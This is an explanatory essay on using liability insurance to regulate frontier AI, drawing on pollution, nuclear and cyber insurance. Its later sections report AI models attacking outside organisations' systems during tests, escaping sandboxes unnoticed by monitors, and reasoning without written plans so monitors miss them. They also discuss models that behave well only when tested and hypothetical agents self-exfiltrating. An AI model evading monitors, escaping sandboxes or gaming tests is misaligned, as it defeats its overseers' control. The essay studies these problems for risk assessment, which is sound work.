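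Cassidy, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Pollution Liability Insurance and Corporate Environmental Compliance in China*, studied Shenzhen, which required electroplaters and circuit board makers to buy pollution insurance. Compared with other industries and with a neighbouring city that had no such requirement, these firms' environmental violations fell by 0.48 per firm per year, or 72 percent. Only about half of the firms bought the insurance, and those that did committed about 0.09 more violations a year than those that didn't. Cassidy and colleagues attribute this to moral hazard, which cancelled part of the gain.

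According to the published version, *Pollution liability insurance and corporate environmental compliance in China* (2026), firms without insurance also improved, possibly because they expected their violations to raise their premiums once they bought it. The improvement could also have come from officials watching these industries more closely, which the comparison can't rule out.

The Shenzhen study comes closest of these to testing for a net regulatory effect, because it compares firms that had to buy insurance with firms that didn't. It found a positive effect, but it measured routine violations that inspectors can find and count.

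### What experience rating needs, and what AI can supply

An insurer that bases a firm's premium on that firm's own claims needs enough claims to tell a dangerous firm from an unlucky one. Suppose one AI developer has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1 in 200 chance. Their chances of going 20 years without one are 82 percent and 90 percent. If an insurer started with no idea which developer was safer and then saw one of them go 20 years without a catastrophe, it could be only about 52.5 percent sure that this was the safer one, and by then either developer might have changed greatly.

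The insurer must also be able to trace a loss to the firm that caused it. A leaking tank is usually under the petrol station that owns it, but nobody may ever connect a piece of malware to the AI model that helped write it, as Schwarcz and Wolff noted. Workplace insurers have a similar problem with diseases that may or may not be work-related. According to OSHwiki, few recognised cases doesn't mean that prevention has worked.

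Finally, losses have to come to light soon after they happen, which usually requires someone to benefit from reporting them. In Germany, injured workers get better treatment if the accident counts as work-related, so they and their doctors have a reason to report it. Injured workers in Sweden and the Netherlands get the same treatment either way, and many work accidents there seem to go unreported. Across Europe, estimates of the share that goes unreported range from less than 10 percent to almost 100 percent. A developer that discovered its model had copied itself to an outside server would have little to gain from telling an insurer that might raise its premium.

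Risk-based premiums suit everyday AI failures much better. If one company's customer service chatbot leads to 200 claims a year and a similar company's leads to 100, an insurer can tell the difference within a year. Customers know which company's chatbot misled them and have a reason to complain. Insurers could probably use such records to charge careless companies more, at least if the companies are large enough to have many claims.

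Even here, a company could keep its premium down by settling complaints quietly instead of fixing the chatbot. A rebate for precautions, like the one in the butchery trade, avoids this because a company can't earn it by hiding failures. But it works only if the insurer knows which precautions to reward.

A good record on everyday failures is also weak evidence about catastrophic risk. A developer can reduce false answers without making its model less useful to someone planning a biological attack. Raising premiums for minor claims can even penalise precautions that prevent serious accidents. In the early German associations, minor accidents tended to rise as serious ones fell.

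In one respect, accurate premiums could do more good in AI than in workplaces. Workers can sometimes demand higher pay for dangerous jobs, which gives employers a reason to improve safety even without insurance. People outside an AI company have no wage to bargain over, so they depend more on the law and on the company's insurer.

Insurers can pay for prevention without basing premiums on each firm's risk. In Finland, a public fund receives 1.7 percent of employers' accident insurance premiums and spends it on safety research. A similar levy on AI insurance could support work on catastrophic risks, but it wouldn't give any one developer a reason to be more careful. To give developers that reason, insurers would have to judge each developer's safeguards before anything went wrong, as the insurers of nuclear reactors do when they base part of the premium on engineering inspections.

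## What nuclear insurers did for reactor safety

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a few firms against accidents that are very rare and very large. When the US government wanted private companies to build reactors in the 1950s, power companies worried about liability and insurers were wary of covering it. Car insurers can predict next year's claims because crashes are common and mostly cheap. Reactor insurers had a handful of planned plants, no accidents to learn from and a worst case far larger than anything they had covered before.

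Insurers charge a lot for that kind of uncertainty. Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Environment and Energy*, describe a survey that asked 463 actuaries what premium they would charge to cover losses from a defective product. The median premium was five times as high when the chance of a loss was uncertain but averaged 1 in 1,000 as when it was known to be 1 in 1,000.

The insurers responded by sharing the risk through a pool, the forerunner of today's American Nuclear Insurers (ANI). *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) reports that the pool offered $60 million of liability cover in 1956, while the most insurers had ever offered any other American industry was $15 million. (The report was drafted for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, which licenses US reactors, and ANI supplied much of the chapter on insurance.) This was not enough to reassure the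 power companies. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act added a government promise to pay the next $500 million and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

### Who pays after a reactor accident

In 1975 Congress began replacing government indemnity for nuclear accidents with money from the industry, and by November 1982 the government no longer indemnified large reactors. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each plant site must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme, these payments would provide about $15 billion. If that runs out, operators may have to pay up to 5 percent more, which brings the total to just over $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has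 promised only to consider further relief.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the second layer as a form of self-insurance by the industry. Apart from a small annual charge, operators pay into it only after an accident, and then in instalments. In 2020 an operator could owe at most about $20.5 million per reactor in one year.

Suppose a reactor causes $10 billion of damage. Its insurers pay $500 million, and the other $9.5 billion is split across 95 reactors at $100 million each. The operator that caused the accident pays the same amount per reactor as every other operator. If better precautions had halved the damage, they would have saved $5 billion in total but only about $53 million per reactor for that operator. This is the same free-rider problem that weakened incentives in the early German associations.

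The law also makes it easier for victims to claim compensation. A site's policy covers anyone who contributed to the accident, apart from the federal government, so victims don't have to work out whether to pursue the operator or the company that made a faulty valve. After a severe accident, the insurers and the operator give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. In return, other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

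The worst US accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, drew on only the first layer of insurance. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The pools paid about $71 million in all, including $29 million for expenses such as lawyers. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million. The NRC then worried that other operators might be unable to pay for a cleanup, so it required them to carry property insurance as well, now at least $1.06 billion per site.

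### The insurers and their inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) had 23 member companies in 2019, which share the premiums and the losses. Its engineers work with specialists in reactor operations and radiation safety. According to ANI's *Engineering for Safety*, they inspect the plants to gather information for setting premiums and recommend ways to make accidents less likely. These inspections are in addition to those by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's own safety body.

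Because there have been so few accidents, ANI sets premiums mainly by judgment. The biggest factors are a reactor's size and its location, since an accident near a city would do more damage. ANI then adjusts the premium up or down for the plant's operating record. Trout, drawing on research by John Gudgel, reports that ANI's inspection score, the Engineering Rating Factor, can add a surcharge. Heal and Kunreuther, however, wrote that premiums did not reflect a plant's performance, and complained that an outage didn't raise them. The two accounts may be compatible if the adjustments are small, but neither source gives their size.

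Even a large surcharge would matter little to a power company. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, so a 20 percent surcharge would cost $220,000 a year. An average US reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts, and at $40 per megawatt-hour it would sell $960,000 of electricity a day. The surcharge would equal less than six hours of sales. Fear of a shutdown gives an operator a much stronger reason to run its plant well.

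ANI's refunds give a plant little extra incentive to avoid claims, because they depend on the whole industry's record and the plant shares the benefit with the other policyholders. ANI puts about three-quarters of each liability premium into a reserve for claims and returns part of the money after ten years. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92 percent of what policyholders had paid into the reserve in 2008.

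The operators insure their property through their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). Operators in the United States set up the first nuclear mutual in 1973 to compete with the insurers' pools, according to *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*. ANI left the direct property business in the late 1990s, and NEIL is now the only company that provides the cleanup cover the NRC requires. NEIL also reinsures ANI, and in 2019 it carried 27 percent of the risk on each of ANI's liability policies. Operators therefore stand to lose money if another member has an accident, whether the damage is on or off the plant site.

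NEIL employs nuclear engineers to help its members prevent losses. It can also demand ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money, although InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited* reports that it has never done so.

### Hostages of each other

After Three Mile Island, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its review teams include engineers on loan from other utilities, who know what a well-run plant looks like and can take good ideas home. INPO normally keeps its findings private.

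*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) reports that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This gives INPO more power than a voluntary club would have, because a utility that left could lose the property insurance that Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules require and that it can't buy anywhere else.

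The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the operators' shared reputation. In one case, which Trout takes from the book, a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings about problems. INPO then took the unusual step of showing the warnings to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Rees found INPO very effective. In an article with Neil Gunningham, he attributed the industry's success at regulating itself partly to peer pressure and shared reputation. But operators also knew that the government might step in if they failed, and this threat gave INPO's warnings much of their force. Without the NRC, the utility's managers might have gone on ignoring them.

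### Did the insurers make reactors safer?

Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), compares insurance for nuclear power, pollution, and health care cybersecurity, and concludes that insurance can improve safety at firms that use new technologies. Gudgel's later article, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023), relates liability and property premiums to measures of nuclear safety. Citing Gudgel's work, Trout reports that American Nuclear Insurers' engineering ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

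The correlation suggests that ANI's engineers can tell a well-run plant from a badly run one, which is an important part of the case for insurers as regulators. But it would also appear if ANI had no effect on safety. Part of it may arise because ANI considers a plant's regulatory performance when it sets premiums.

The timing of the improvement doesn't isolate the insurers' effect either. Insurers issued their first policy to a reactor operator in 1958, and Three Mile Island melted down in 1979. Heal and Kunreuther point out that all the US meltdowns, and most of the near misses, happened in the 1960s and 1970s. Liability insurance was in place for most of that time, so it wasn't enough by itself to prevent them. After 1979, operators founded INPO, the NRC tightened its rules, and engineers learned from twenty years of running reactors. No American company has run a commercial power reactor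 without oversight from a public licensing authority, so nobody can say how much insurers alone would have improved safety.

How much credit INPO and the insurers deserve depends partly on how good the NRC was. Heal and Kunreuther think the NRC oversaw safety poorly because it had grown too close to the industry. If that is right, INPO and the insurers may have mattered more than their supporters can prove.

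Trout also cites evidence that insurers judged the risk of an accident better than the government did. A 1981 study worked out from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's best-known estimate, from 1975, was once in 20,000 years. An NRC study of actual events in 1992 suggested that the insurers' figure had been closer to the truth.

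A premium is an unreliable guide to how likely an insurer thinks an accident is, because it also covers expenses, profit and the extra charge for uncertainty that the actuaries' survey found, and ANI returns much of it later. The estimate of one accident per 400 reactor-years also fits the later record badly. With about a hundred reactors running, it would mean a damaged core roughly every four years, but the United States has had none since 1979. Either reactors became far safer or the insurers' prices overstated the danger.

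### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics argue that the Price-Anderson Act makes the public carry most of the risk of a nuclear disaster. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* (2016) argues that the Act's liability cap leaves the public to bear the largest losses, and that pooling losses under the cap gives operators no reason to consider the dangers of a particular plant or location. The economist Anthony Heyes likewise wrote in 2002 that the Act had largely removed individual operators' liability for damage outside their plants.

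Damage above the cap could be enormous. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $200 billion of damage, over twelve times what the American scheme now holds. Heal and Kunreuther considered the Indian Point plant, 24 miles north of New York City, where a 1982 government study estimated that a meltdown and release of radiation could kill 64,000 people. At $6 million per life, the deaths alone would cost $384 billion. Allowing for the small chance of a disaster, they estimated the government's expected liability for accidents in general to be in the billions of dollars.

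Arceneaux and colleagues reply that the Act has met its goals at a "negligible cost to the public", since the government's formal promise to cover large reactors ended in 1982. They accept that a rare, severe accident could cost more than the scheme can pay. The cost to the public has been negligible because no such accident has happened, but a promise of rescue can be valuable even before it is used.

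The industry has a better reply in the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*, which argues that the state is the insurer of last resort for every other industry too. Radetzki and Radetzki, in *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities*, agree that governments in rich countries regularly pay for the worst industrial catastrophes, but they count this as a subsidy to all the industries that benefit.

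Pooling may weaken safety incentives more than the cap does. A $16 billion cap does little to change the incentives of a company that would go bankrupt long before paying that much. But pooling means that even a solvent operator bears only about 1 percent per reactor of the losses between $500 million and the cap. ANI also loses no more from a $100 billion disaster than from a $500 million accident, so it has no financial reason to pay for a precaution that only reduces the damage from accidents that already exceed $500 million.

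### Trout's proposal for AI

Trout's 2024 paper proposes adapting this system to frontier AI. The adapted system would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

A developer's liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited. Only the developer would be liable, as reactor operators effectively are, so insurers would not have to cover the same disaster through several companies' policies. The cap would make the risk insurable and keep premiums affordable. Trout argues that a cap need not encourage recklessness, because a company can never pay more than it owns. A cap set well above a developer's assets, together with compulsory insurance, would make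 the developer face more of the cost of a disaster than it does now. He doubts that raising the cap much beyond, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful.

As in his later work, Trout predicts that insurers would study the risk and inspect developers. The losses would be too large for any one company, so insurers would have to pool their money, as ANI's members do. Pooling would also remove the rivals who might poach their customers. Trout says this would complement public regulation rather than replace it, and he leaves uninsurable losses to government schemes. He would allow a mutual as an alternative to a commercial pool.

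The nuclear record supports his prediction about inspections, but it gives less support to the idea that private insurers would have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. After six decades with only one major claim, insurers had not raised their limit in real terms. ANI offered $450 million in 2019, while the pool's original limit of $60 million was worth about $546 million in 2019 money. ANI's members did keep more of the risk themselves, 66 percent in 2019 against about 31 percent in 1998. A cap of $200 billion for AI would be 400 times ANI's current limit, so most of the money would have to come from the developers or the government.

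### How far the comparison holds

A reactor accident happens in a known place, and the main danger is the release of radioactive material, so insurers could write one definition of nuclear damage into the special policies and exclude that damage from other policies. Even so, proving that radiation caused a particular illness is hard, and some claims have concerned exposures from decades earlier. ANI has spent almost two and a half times as much on legal and other expenses as on payments to claimants. AI catastrophes could take many forms and could be hard to trace to a model, as with AI-written malware. Insurers would probably spend years in court over which disasters counted as Critical AI Occurrences.

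A meltdown also destroys the operator's own plant. At Three Mile Island, the cleanup alone cost more than thirteen times what the insurers paid for harm to outsiders. Operators and their mutual insurer therefore have a strong reason to prevent accidents even if they care nothing about the neighbours. A developer whose model helps someone make a biological weapon might lose customers and face new laws, but its computers and other models would still work. Liability would therefore have to provide more of the incentive to prevent harm in AI.

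Reactors are also easier to study than AI models. ANI's engineers can return to the same reactor for decades, and the industry has detailed methods for estimating how a chain of failures could damage a core. The first insurers of reactors knew little about them too, so it would be unfair to hold AI to this standard. But those insurers covered reactors in the technology's most dangerous period, when they set prices mainly by judgment and could not prevent the meltdowns. Heal and Kunreuther suggest that a reactor design is riskiest when it is new. If the same is true of AI models, developers that replace theirs every few months may always be in the riskiest period.

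In 2020 the United States had 94 reactors at 56 sites, which was few for an insurer but enough to share a large bill. With only five AI developers, each would have to pay $3 billion to match the nuclear industry's second layer of coverage, and $40 billion to cover a $200 billion disaster. A start-up might not have the money when the bill arrived. NEIL guards against members being unable to pay by requiring them to hold an investment-grade credit rating or put up collateral, which some developers would struggle to do. But a group that small has much less of a free-rider problem, so its members would have more reason to check on one another.

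The largest difference between reactors and frontier AI is that nobody can run a reactor without a licence, which the NRC can take away, while developers in the United States don't need a licence to train or release a frontier model. INPO could threaten a utility's managers because it could inform the NRC, and the law made insurance a condition of operating. Compulsory insurance would give an AI insurer some of the NRC's power, because the insurer could refuse cover. It would also give the insurer a responsibility that ANI has never carried alone, since the NRC's inspectors may still find a problem that ANI's engineers miss.

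## Can an insurer judge how safe an AI developer is?

American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect reactors and adjusts premiums partly on what they find. Cyber insurers, which cover companies against hacking and data theft, usually ask the company to fill in a form instead. Cyber insurance is the closest existing business to AI insurance because it also covers failures of fast-changing software. Sceptics cite its record as their main evidence that insurers couldn't tell a safe AI developer from a careless one.

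### What cyber insurers know about a customer

The form is a long questionnaire about the company's security. A typical question is whether staff need multi-factor authentication to log in, meaning a second proof of identity such as a code on a phone. Schwarcz and Wolff object that the answers often miss how the company has set up a safeguard. For example, a firm might require the second proof for email but not for its IT contractor's remote login. It could tick the box in good faith and still leave attackers a way in.

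Insurers can also scan a company's systems from outside. A scan can find a server running old software or a login page that shouldn't be open to the public. It can't show whether the backups work or how far an intruder could get once inside.

An insurer that knew every customer's safeguards would still need to know how well each one works. Schwarcz and Wolff report that cyber insurers often lack good evidence on this, even for the controls they most commonly require. For years American companies had to report breaches of personal data but few other attacks, so most early cyber policies covered only data breaches. Insurers' own claims files should have provided the missing evidence, but their lawyers sometimes keep details of a victim's safeguards out of the files because they worry about creating evidence for lawsuits.

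Suppose multi-factor authentication, properly installed, halves a company's yearly chance of a successful attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. An insurer has 10,000 customers, and 5,000 of them say on their application form that they use it, but 1,500 of those have left a gap that makes it useless. The insurer will see about 65 attacks among the companies that said they use it and 100 among the rest, so the safeguard will seem to prevent 35 percent of attacks instead of 50. Investigators could tell the insurer that 30 of the 65 victims had the gap, which would let it ask a better question on next year's form. But if lawyers keep that finding out of the file, the insurer may conclude that the safeguard is weaker than it is.

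### Pricing a market and pricing a customer

Trout points out that cyber insurers have nevertheless made money through some very bad years. In 2017 the WannaCry attack cost insurers about $60 million and the NotPetya attack about $3 billion. The loss ratio for cyber insurance that year was only 32.4 percent, lower than in earlier years, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Among the insurers that write the largest and most complex cyber policies, only the worst-hit few paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017, and they typically recovered within a year or two. In 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Early reports suggested that it didn't raise premiums much.

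The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Trout says that insurers usually aim for a loss ratio of 40 to 60 percent and that a ratio below 40 suggests they are charging too much. Other kinds of insurance also paid for part of the damage. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property policies, which wouldn't count as a cyber loss. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers also stay profitable by excluding or capping catastrophic losses.

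Cyber insurers did badly in 2020 and 2021, when claims jumped and they raised premiums sharply. Trout blames the pandemic, because companies had sent staff home in a hurry and criminals exploited people's fear. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the same episode as a wave of ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand payment. They date it to 2019 and 2020, which would mean it began before the pandemic. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels, which fits Trout's explanation but could also mean that the controls insurers now insist on have worked.

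A healthy loss ratio is weak evidence that an insurer can judge individual customers, as Trout accepts. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies of the same size. Half are careful and have a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 million claim, and half are careless and have a 3 percent chance. The insurer can expect 20 claims a year, totaling $20 million. If it charges every company $40,000, it collects $40 million and has a loss ratio of 50 percent, in the middle of the target range, without knowing which companies are careful.

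Suppose a careless company could become careful for $15,000 a year. That would cut its expected claims by $20,000, but its premium would stay at $40,000, so the company would have no reason to spend the money unless it worried about losses its policy doesn't cover.

An insurer that could tell the two groups apart could offer the careful companies cover for $20,000 and still have a loss ratio of 50 percent. The first insurer would be left with the careless companies and a loss ratio of 75 percent. Yet Schwarcz and Wolff find that most cyber premiums still depend on revenue or industry, after more than two decades of competition. Either insurers can't tell their customers apart or doing so costs more than it earns.

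An insurer of frontier developers would have too few customers to rely on pricing the market as a whole. Suppose it covers five developers for $500 million each, charges each $10 million a year, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of a catastrophe that uses up the whole policy. On average, the insurer would pay out half its premiums in claims. But in about 95 percent of years it would pay no claims, and in nearly all the others its claims would be ten times its premiums. If the true chance were 2 percent, the insurer would lose money on average after expenses and could easily go ten years without noticing, so it would have to judge the developers by something other than their claims.

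### What an underwriter could inspect

Cyber insurers' checklists won't help much. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that aims to give insurers evidence about AI risk, reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 to see whether a standard cyber control would have made a difference. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* that Kenneally found no applicable control for 329 of them and only partial help for the other 28. An AI system can invent a legal citation, for example, without anyone breaking into anything. Kenneally judged the incidents herself and has a commercial interest in the answer. Companies also tend to keep security failures quiet, so a public database probably understates how often ordinary controls would help. But the share with no applicable control is so large that a more independent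 reviewer would probably reach the same main conclusion.

The checklists remain useful for one part of the job, which is judging how well a developer protects a frontier model's weights, the files that contain the trained model. A thief would have to get past the same kinds of defences as any other intruder, so an insurer could hire ordinary security auditors to check them.

An underwriter could start with what developers publish about themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, is low. Its eight main claims include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they hide, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit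 the harm if a model did misbehave. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may notice they are being tested more often than it believes. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, raised the same problem in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by an earlier model. A model that behaves well only during tests would look safe to both the developer and the insurer.

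Anthropic raised its estimate of one misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after its models had attacked outside organisations during internal tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). An insurer would want to know this, but if it simply based premiums on such ratings, a developer that admitted to more risk would pay more than one that kept quiet, and developers would soon report less candidly.

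So the insurer would need someone else to check the developer's safety claims, and METR has come closest to doing that. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk. But they found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

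They agreed mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent one. Limited capability protects an insurer only until the next model arrives. It also can't justify charging Anthropic less than a rival with similar models and worse safeguards, because the rival's models would be equally limited.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or cut any part of it, but made no cuts.

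METR had much more access for a second project that autumn, on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help competitors. This would be less of a problem for an insurer, which has to set a price rather than convince the public, so it could see everything and promise to keep it secret. But it would also have to persuade the reinsurers who share its risk, and they might reasonably ask to see the evidence too.

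Good access also didn't produce a clear answer. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain. Anthropic had stated in August that it hadn't crossed its early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. If a premium had depended on that threshold, the insurer and Anthropic would now be disputing whether it had been crossed.

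An insurer can charge riskier developers more if it can compare developers, even without knowing exactly how dangerous each one is. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a step towards such comparisons. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which assessed over the same four weeks whether AI agents inside each company might start running outside its control. An insurer could build on this kind of exercise, especially if it made taking part a condition of cover, because a developer that expects to compare badly could otherwise decline.

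### Incidents that the developer missed

A developer's past incidents might seem the strongest evidence of how safe it is. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left it online. Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity.

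The search missed a set of transcripts it should have included. Anthropic noticed them in August while preparing files for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first pass flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the new search found nothing else as serious.

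If an insurer had asked Anthropic in the spring for a list of such incidents, Anthropic could have honestly answered that it knew of none. This problem differs from the secrecy that Schwarcz and Wolff describe, because Anthropic would not have been hiding anything it knew. But the case also supports the argument for insurance, because Anthropic found the missing transcripts while preparing to show its records to an outsider. An insurer that asked for records every year would prompt more such searches.

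Anthropic could search again because it had kept the transcripts. However, it relied on Claude to review Claude's own transcripts, and an insurer would probably want a different reviewer for at least a sample.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers increasingly let AI agents work through long tasks on their own while a second AI system monitors them. The monitor reads the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which the agent plans its next steps. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended, which is much the same as what an underwriter wants to know.

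UK AISI reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the announcement, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One of the tests measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested previously. A monitor that reads an agent's working can't detect a plan the agent never wrote down.

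In another test, the institute told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs. The institute also tested a version of the model without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

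OpenAI's researchers expect models to keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training makes models better at reasoning without writing it down. The outside group METR also found several new weaknesses when it stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

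A drop in recorded incidents can mislead an insurer. Suppose a developer's monitor catches 80 percent of serious misbehaviour one year and 40 percent the next, because the new model is harder to read. If the model misbehaves 10 times in the first year and 15 times in the second, the developer will record 8 incidents and then 6. An insurer that based premiums on recorded incidents would give a discount to a developer whose models had become more dangerous. Fuel tank insurers don't have this problem, because leaked fuel stays in the ground and can be found later.

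An insurer could deal with this problem by using tests like the institute's, which measured models on a common scale before release. It could use the results to estimate how much a monitor is likely to miss, and take that into account when reading the developer's incident record.

### Estimating a loss that has never happened

An insurer without past claims to count can still estimate a loss using causal risk modelling. The insurer breaks the accident into steps, estimates the chance of each and multiplies those chances together.

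Take a developer whose AI agents write code inside its own network. Suppose the insurer estimates a 10 percent chance that an agent will try to copy itself to an outside computer in a given year. It puts the chance that the sandbox fails to stop the attempt at 20 percent, the chance that the monitor misses it at 25 percent, and the chance that the copy then does serious damage at 10 percent. Together these give

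0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.0005

or a 1 in 2,000 chance a year. If the damage would be $4 billion, the expected loss is $2 million a year. A second monitor that caught half of what the first one missed would cut that to $1 million, so the insurer could take up to $1 million off the premium of a developer that installed one. It can offer this discount without ever having seen such an accident.

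But each number is partly a guess. If each of the four chances could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of nine. The expected loss would then be between about $220,000 and $18 million. Models like this have misled experts before. The American government used one for its reassuring 1975 estimate of reactor risk, and four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down.

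But the second monitor halves the expected loss whichever of these figures is right. An insurer can therefore be fairly sure that a safeguard is worth having while being very unsure what to charge. The second monitor reduces the loss this much only if it catches different things from the first. If both read the same chain of thought, and the agent has learned to plan without writing its plans down, the second will miss nearly everything the first misses.

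A causal model also covers only the accidents that someone has thought of. Trout gives the coronavirus pandemic as an example. Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years and came through fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Some believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Similarly, before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Trout concludes that insurers are reasonably good at pricing dangers they have recognised and very bad at pricing the ones they haven't.

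Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't fill in the "catastrophic event space", the set of possible disasters to which they could assign probabilities, because nobody has anticipated many of the dangers from frontier AI. They think this is the central weakness of current work on AI risk. They propose that some people invent and refine stories about how a disaster might happen, while others do the underwriting by estimating how likely each story is and how much damage it would do.

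A writer might start with a single line saying that an AI agent escapes and attacks a chain of hospitals. An underwriter could do very little with that. Carpenter and colleagues recommend "thick" stories, with detail about what causes each step and what could have prevented it. So the writer might add that the agent found a password in an old file, that the monitor checked only its actions, and that the developer noticed nine days later, although a routine check of outgoing traffic would have caught it on the first day. The underwriter can now estimate each step separately and ask how many developers run that check. If they all do, the writer has to find another way for the agent to escape, and the revised story may reveal a weakness that nobody had considered.

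Carpenter and colleagues also find it valuable to keep the writers independent of the underwriters. A writer who has spent weeks on a story may come to believe in it, and an underwriter who also had to write the stories might avoid any that would make a policy unsellable. They also suggest working on several kinds of risk in parallel, which might reveal links between them. Before the pandemic, life insurers had models of disease and cyber insurers had models of hacking, but the cyber insurers did not expect a disease to lead to more hacking.

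These recommendations come from a theoretical model of the process, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the process can't remove the deep uncertainty about AI. It should give insurers a better list of possible disasters and safeguards against them, but someone still has to guess the probabilities. Trout suggests that a law requiring AI insurance could also require insurers to search systematically for new threats, as American law on terrorism insurance does. Insurers might otherwise skip this work, because an insurer that discovers a new danger has to charge for it, while its competitors don't until they discover it too.

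### Conditions when prices are too crude

Refusing to cover developers that lack a safeguard, as Trout suggests, works only if the insurer can find out whether they have it. The gap in the multi-factor authentication example shows how hard that can be. That requirement spread through cyber insurance partly because it is easy to put on a form. If an AI insurer asked "Do you monitor your agents?", every frontier developer would probably say yes, so the answer wouldn't help the insurer tell them apart. The insurer could instead plant examples of misbehaviour in the developer's logs and count how many the monitor catches. Some companies already sell certificates based on tests of AI systems, which would spare the insurer some of this work if the tests are good enough.

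Unlike accurate premiums, conditions on coverage don't reward developers for doing more than the minimum, because a developer that only just meets a condition gets the same policy as one that goes far beyond it. An insurer can raise the minimum every year, but it must know what the new minimum should be.

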